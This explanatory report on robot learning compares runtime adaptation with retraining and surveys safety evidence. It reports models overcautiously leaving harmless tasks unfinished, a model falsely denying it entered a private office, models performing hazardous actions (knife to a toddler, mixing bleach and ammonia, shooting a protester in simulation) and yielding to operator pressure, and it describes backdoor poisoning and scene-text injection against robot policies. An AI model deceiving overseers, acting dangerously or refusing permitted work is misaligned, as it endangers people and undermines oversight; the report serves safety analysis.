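In one test, a robot watched a person assemble an electrical circuit and then had to build the same one. With RoboTTT, whose memory uses gradient updates during deployment, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With a memory that doesn't use them, it succeeded in none, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. In a second test, a person removed a part that the robot had already fitted to a toy car. The robot put the part back in 33 of 40 attempts with RoboTTT and 31 with the other memory, compared with at most 21 for policies without a long memory. Having a long memory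 clearly helped in this test, but whether the memory used gradient updates made little difference.

RoboTTT resets its fast weights to their starting values before each attempt, so it loses what it learned sooner than a robot that saves lessons in a text file. It also needs extensive training beforehand, with 30,000 steps on 16 data-centre processors and 20,000 more steps for each task.

Part of that training can teach the policy to learn from its mistakes. In a procedure called DAgger Distillation, the fast weights receive the whole attempt, including the robot's errors, but the policy learns to imitate only the human corrections, so it learns which correction follows which mistake. With the same 100 corrected attempts, DAgger Distillation improved the task scores of the two policies with long memories by 33% on average, while ordinary DAgger improved them by 13%.

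*WAM-TTT* (2026) uses fast weights to store videos of people instead of the robot's own history. Before the robot starts, the software updates the fast weights so that the model predicts a few unlabelled videos of the task more accurately, then keeps these weights fixed while the robot works. Across nine tasks in unfamiliar homes, the robot completed 46.2% of the work on average, compared with 32.5% without the videos and 7.1% with the same videos in the model's context.

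The 7.1% is a poor measure of what context can do, because the model had not learned at scale to use videos in that way. On one task, a better method of putting videos in the context reached 50.0%, compared with 66.7% for WAM-TTT and 44.4% without adaptation. WAM-TTT also depends on earlier training with 2,286 paired recordings of people and robots. Without that stage, progress fell from 100% to 9% on one task and from 88.9% to 0% on another. Even with it, the videos reduced progress on a paper-stamping task from 33.3% to 8.3%, perhaps because they didn't show how to align the stamp precisely.

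### Turning recoveries into training data

A recovery that works at run time can become training data, so that the policy eventually manages without help. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, do this in simulation, with GPT-6 Astra as the programmer:

1. The policy attempts its tasks, and Astra sorts a sample of the failures into groups with the same cause.
2. For each group, Astra writes one program that detects the failure and another that recovers from it. The recovery program has to work in at least 70% of cases that Astra didn't use while writing it.
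3. The software changes the positions of objects and the robot slightly, runs the recovery program in each new situation, and saves the successful recordings.
4. The policy trains on equal shares of these recordings and the original demonstrations, a mix meant to limit forgetting. It then works without Astra, and its remaining failures start the next round.

After two rounds, the success rate rose from 79% to 93% on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, from 79% to 91% on ten kitchen tasks, and from 23% to 34% on six long household tasks. After the first round, the policy also recovered on its own from 54% of the targeted failures on RoboTwin, up from 18%.

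But a recovery that saves one attempt isn't necessarily a good demonstration to train on. On a task that involved picking up rubbish, Qi and colleagues also tried writing a separate recovery for every failure. Training on recordings of those recoveries lowered the policy's success rate from 42.5% to 20%, while the full method raised it to 58%. With 40 attempts each, the drop could be chance, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be. Qi and colleagues attribute the poor result to inconsistent recoveries, because a robot with many joints can solve the same problem in many ways and a policy learns poorly from a mixture of them.

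Producing the recordings for that task took 36 hours of graphics-card time, plus development and testing, and Astra processed 261 million tokens (pieces of text). When a person can show the right recovery in five minutes, asking them may be cheaper. The programs also rely on the simulator for object positions, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate.

Engineers who retrain a robot that uses runtime recovery also have to update its monitors and recovery programs, because the improved policy starts to fail in new ways. The first detectors assigned at least 94% of the original policy's failures to the right cause, but only 54–72% of the updated policy's failures. After Astra revised the detectors, they were about as accurate as they had been on the original policy.

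### Choosing a route

Two facts decide most cases: whether the robot already has the skill, and how often it will need it.

1. **Test the skill.** An operator gives the robot the clearest demonstration or instruction available and watches what it does. If it makes the right motion once it has this information, the skill exists. If it chooses the right motion but can't carry it out, the skill is missing or too weak. Ten failures in ten tries still allow for a true success rate of up to about 26%, so a short test settles only clear cases.
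2. **If the skill exists, adapt at run time first.** The robot can finish the current job, and the software can store the demonstration or lesson together with the conditions under which it worked.
3. **Estimate how often the situation will recur.** If the expected number of attempts exceeds n, with testing included in the cost, retraining is worthwhile. The stored demonstrations and successful recoveries can then serve as training data, provided that they solve the problem in a consistent way.
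4. **If the skill is missing and the situation is rare, work around it.** A person can do the job, or an engineer can write a program if the motion is simple.
5. **If the skill is missing and the situation is common, retrain.** The new data must include the missing motion, because practice alone won't help a robot that never succeeds.

Suppose a family opens its push-latch drawer five times a day. If the robot can already press things, one demonstration may be enough for it to open the drawer today. With the illustrative figures above, including half an hour of testing, retraining would break even after about a month. If the same latch were on a cupboard that the family opens twice a year, breaking even would take 73 years, so the robot should keep using the demonstration.

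## Which route is easier to keep safe and secure?

Retraining is easier to test because it produces a fixed version of the policy that engineers can examine before any customer's robot uses it. Runtime adaptation is easier to inspect and undo, since each lesson or demonstration is stored separately and a person can read and delete it. But a robot may act on a new lesson within a day of storing it, long after the robot's last safety test.

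### What to check again after a change

If engineers retrain a robot to press push latches, they have to retest pouring and wiping as well as drawers. This is expensive, but the robots in people's homes then run the same weights as the tested robots. The results therefore stay useful until the next update, as long as the test conditions resemble those in the homes.

Now suppose the robot keeps its old weights and stores the lesson "if a smooth front doesn't move when pulled, press it". Anyone who reads this can guess where it might go wrong. An oven with a touch panel also has a smooth front, and pressing it could switch the oven on. Engineers can test that one case quickly, but a robot may use several lessons together. PhysMem's planner, for example, receives up to five principles at a time, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five from a memory of 100. Engineers can't test every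 combination that might come up, even though most never will.

Rare mistakes make testing harder still. In Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, the example is a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and still makes 100 mistakes a day, because it makes 10,000 movements. Suppose the aim is fewer than one dangerous mistake in 10,000 movements. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 movements without a dangerous mistake, if the movements are independent:

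(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

That is three days of work for this robot. Retraining restarts the count, which is tolerable if a new version comes out every few months. A robot that adds a lesson every evening never completes three days with the same memory. Engineers could freeze the memory during the test, but then the result wouldn't cover what the robot learns afterwards.

A more practical approach is to restrict what a lesson can change. If lessons can only select among permitted actions, and can't raise the force limit or unlock a new tool, engineers can test those restrictions once instead of testing every lesson.

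Retrained policies also need tests that weren't used to develop the repair. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives an example from language models. Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other models. The researchers then tried the best methods on evaluations that Claude had not seen, and checked whether the corrected models had lost any abilities, for instance by refusing more tasks. The equivalent for a household robot would be to test it in kitchens that weren't used to develop the repair, and to check that it can still do all its old chores.

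### When a general model handles the unfamiliar part

Many of the recoveries, plans and lessons described earlier came from a general model, which adds a kind of risk that older robots didn't have. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) points out that robot safety research used to be mostly about avoiding collisions and nearby hazards. A robot run by a general model also needs what the paper calls semantic safety, which depends on what the objects are and who is nearby. For example, handing over a knife slowly and gently is fine if the other person is a cook, but may not be if it is someone else.

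*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they responded to text descriptions of the situations, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another scenario, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

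The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often such failures would happen in homes. The contrast with text matters more, because it means a developer can't rely on a model's good answers in a chat when deciding whether to let it control a robot in unfamiliar situations.

The false denials raise a further problem for robots that learn from experience, because systems such as PragmaBot rely on the model's account of what happened. It isn't known whether a model that misleads a person would also write a misleading lesson, but the possibility is a good reason to keep a record that the model didn't write.

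Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in simulation and on a real robot in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. They gave seven general models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text. In simulation, they refused 25% when they wrote programs for the robot and 19% when they saw camera images and chose the gripper's positions. Six of the models also controlled a real two-armed robot in the second way, and they refused 18% of 612 attempts.

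Failure to identify objects explains only some of this. In one simulated test, the models received a list of the objects on the table and still refused only 18% of the time. Given the same list, they refused to put a lithium power bank in water in 68 of 70 text conversations, but never when controlling the robot. On the real robot, Fable 5.1 read the labels on bottles of ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 attempts, yet tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21.

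The models also rarely refused a task after starting it. Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came at that stage, and in 11 of these the warning sign was already legible in the first image. This is a serious weakness for runtime adaptation, because a robot that changes its plan partway through a task may create a hazard that wasn't there at the start. The software should therefore require a new safety check with each new plan.

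### Hazards that nobody mentioned

A household robot is more likely to receive an innocent request in a dangerous scene than a dangerous request. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) presents eleven such tasks, set in a laboratory and a kitchen. In one, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each task has six versions, from a chat about an imaginary robot to full control of a simulated arm, and all six contain the information needed to recognise the hazard.

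Across six models, the average share of attempts that included a dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Dangerous actions in chat | Dangerous actions with the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

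Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in all six versions without a clear trend, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 10%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that every model, including the same two GPT models, refused less when it controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks and controls. Alt's models called ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and could look up records, while most of Sun and colleagues' robot tests required the model to choose individual movements. Either difference could matter, as could the small number of tasks in both studies.

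The safest models in Alt's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were also cautious when they didn't need to be. In the two versions where models worked step by step, one using text descriptions and one using the simulated arm, they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, respectively, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. When a dangerous task had a safe solution, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife, they declined in 84% of attempts. Runtime adaptation is meant to find another way to do a job, and all six models were worse at this when they worked step by step. When a safe solution existed, they took it in 29% of attempts on average, compared with 55% when they gave a single answer.

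Alt also tested whether models give way when a person insists. If a model declined, a scripted operator offered a reassurance such as "the fridge is fine", then appealed to authority, and then repeated the request. These replies contained no new information about the hazard, but they still led to the dangerous action in 10% of cases in chat and 22% when the model worked step by step. Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 step-by-step attempts and gave way to the operator in another 54. The GPT models never gave way.

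A person who can teach a robot through its context can also talk some robots out of a correct refusal. Alt suggests that an override should count only if the person names the specific hazard and has the authority to accept it.

These studies tested only general models, so they don't show that retrained policies are safer. A specialised policy trained on successful demonstrations probably had no examples of refusal to learn from, so its training would not stop it from moving a knife to a toy box if it were able to.

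Replacing a robot's general model can drastically change how the robot behaves, even if its movement policy and memory stay the same. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. When the model runs on another company's servers, that company can replace it, so a robot's owner can rely on "fixed weights" only if the contract or the software also fixes the version.

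### Poisoned data and corrupted context

The failures described so far were all accidents. An attacker could also try to change what a robot has learned, and runtime adaptation and retraining are vulnerable to this in different ways.

Retraining is vulnerable to poisoned data. Someone who can alter part of the training set may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the policy misbehave only when a trigger appears. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, did this in simulation by poisoning only 1% of the training data. When the trigger was present, the policy, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 86.4% of attempts. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 95.2% of attempts at ordinary tasks, about what an unpoisoned policy scores on the LIBERO benchmark. An engineer who tested only ordinary tasks would have no reason to suspect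 the backdoor, however many tests they ran.

Their method also controls how the policy trains, so the obvious danger is a ready-made policy from an untrustworthy supplier. *State Backdoor* (2026) considers an attacker with less access, who can alter the data but doesn't know the model or control its training. The arm's starting position triggers the attack, which makes the robot fail its task, for example by dropping an object on the way. A company that collects recordings from thousands of homes would have to take this possibility seriously.

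An attacker who poisons training data can teach a policy actions it couldn't perform before, just as an engineer can by retraining it. *AttackVLA* (2025), which tested attacks in simulation and on physical robots, argues that backdoors suit targeted attacks for this reason. Deceptive inputs at run time can only misuse abilities the robot already has, but that is still dangerous if the robot can carry knives or boiling water.

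Runtime adaptation is vulnerable wherever information enters the context. An attacker might give a false instruction, put misleading text where the robot's camera will see it, supply a bad demonstration, or edit a stored lesson. Alt cites several studies of robots run by general models in which researchers attacked the instructions or placed text in the scene. The danger from a corrupted memory is harder to measure, but accidental errors, such as the mistaken lesson about putting a pen in a holder, show that bad entries can do harm. Deliberate errors could be worse, because an attacker can choose their wording and timing.

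| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Can a person spot it? | How far it spreads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or weights | The dataset, the training process or the supplied model | Rarely, unless a test happens to include the trigger | Every robot that receives the version | Attacks on policies in simulation and on physical robots |
| Instructions or text in the scene | A chance to speak to the robot or put something in view | Often, if the software keeps the inputs | Usually one robot, while the input lasts | Attacks on robots run by general models |
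| Stored demonstrations and lessons | The memory, or a way to make the robot store something false | Often for written lessons, less easily for recordings | One robot, or all robots that share the memory | Inference from accidental errors |

Attackers can therefore reach a robot's context more easily than its weights, but tampering with the weights is harder to undo. Once someone finds a bad lesson in the context, deleting it takes seconds. Restoring older weights removes a backdoor only if they predate the poisoning, and nobody may know when that happened.

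Combining the routes can also let an attack on one affect the other. If a robot in one kitchen stores a false demonstration and its developer later trains on stored demonstrations, the false demonstration can affect the weights of every robot. Engineers who turn runtime recoveries into training data should record where each one came from, so that they can remove it and retrain if its source turns out to be untrustworthy.

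### What European law and robot standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies to machinery placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old and new rules, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 fall under the older Machinery Directive.

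The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess before sale. Two concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure a safety function, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. The regulation doesn't mention artificial intelligence by name here, but the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that the wording covers AI-based safety systems.

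On a plain reading, a policy that folds towels doesn't fall into these categories just because it learns, since folding towels isn't a "safety function". Stopping the arm when a child reaches in is one, so a learned monitor that does this probably falls into them. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep basic protection, such as a speed limit, in simple software that doesn't learn.

The wording also doesn't separate systems that change their weights from systems that change their context. A network that engineers retrain in a laboratory and then freeze doesn't evolve by itself in a customer's home, but a safety system with fixed weights and a growing memory might, since its behaviour changes with every lesson. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether "self-evolving" covers that case, so a manufacturer can't assume that fixed weights exempt a system from the extra assessment.

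After a sale, duties fall on those who modify machinery as well as on the original manufacturer. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the new rules will require them to assess the risk. The regulation also makes security part of safety. Manufacturers have to design in "protection against corruption", the Law Society of Ireland reports, which is relevant to both poisoned updates and tampered memories.

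Technical standards will supply much of the detail. Existing robot standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, start from a risk assessment. Whoever is responsible for the robot should revisit that assessment when a change introduces a hazard it didn't cover. A retrained policy that moves the robot faster could introduce such a hazard, as could a lesson that makes the robot press on surfaces it didn't touch before.

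### Safeguards that work for both routes

Limits on speed, force and reach protect people only if the learning system can't change them, so they should run separately from the policy, the general model and the memory. A person should also be able to cut the power. Anthropic describes an event where a robot dog followed its instructions and ran towards a team of programmers. The organiser grabbed it and switched it off before anyone was hurt. This worked because the switch didn't depend on the software controlling the robot, but someone had to be close enough to reach it.

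A robot can hand a toddler a knife, or pour bleach into acid, without moving fast or pressing hard, so motion limits won't prevent these harms. Alt proposes a second check on each command, such as comparing every "pour" with the records of what the containers hold. A check that reads only the model's own output for warnings would miss many dangerous attempts. In *SayDo*, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of dangerous attempts, but when they worked step by step, the figure was only 55%, and in 32% they didn't mention the hazard at all.

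Logs should record the camera images, the commands, the versions of all models, and the lessons and demonstrations in the context at each decision. Without those lessons and demonstrations, an investigator may not be able to reproduce what the robot did, because the memory will have changed since then. The model's own report isn't enough, as Fable 5.1's denials show.

To make rollback possible, engineers need to save the weights and the memory together. A lesson that suits one version of a policy may not suit another, just as RoboCoEvo's failure detectors became much less accurate after the policy changed. Restoring last month's weights but keeping this month's lessons would create an untested combination. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits for the older version, such as the fallback plans that FORTRESS prepares in advance.

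Staged release means giving a change to a few robots first. Suppose a new version makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 attempts, and each robot makes 50 attempts a day. If a thousand robots receive the version at once, they will make about 50 serious mistakes on the first day. If ten robots try it for a week, they will make three or four on average, and there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.999³⁵⁰⁰) that they will make at least one. Lessons can be staged too. The robot that learned a lesson can use it under tight limits while the company tests it before sharing it with other robots.

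A staged release reveals only problems that occur during the trial. A backdoor may stay hidden all week because its trigger never appears, and a lesson that becomes outdated when the family replaces its oven will look correct until then. The motion limits and the checks on individual commands therefore have to stay in place after the release.
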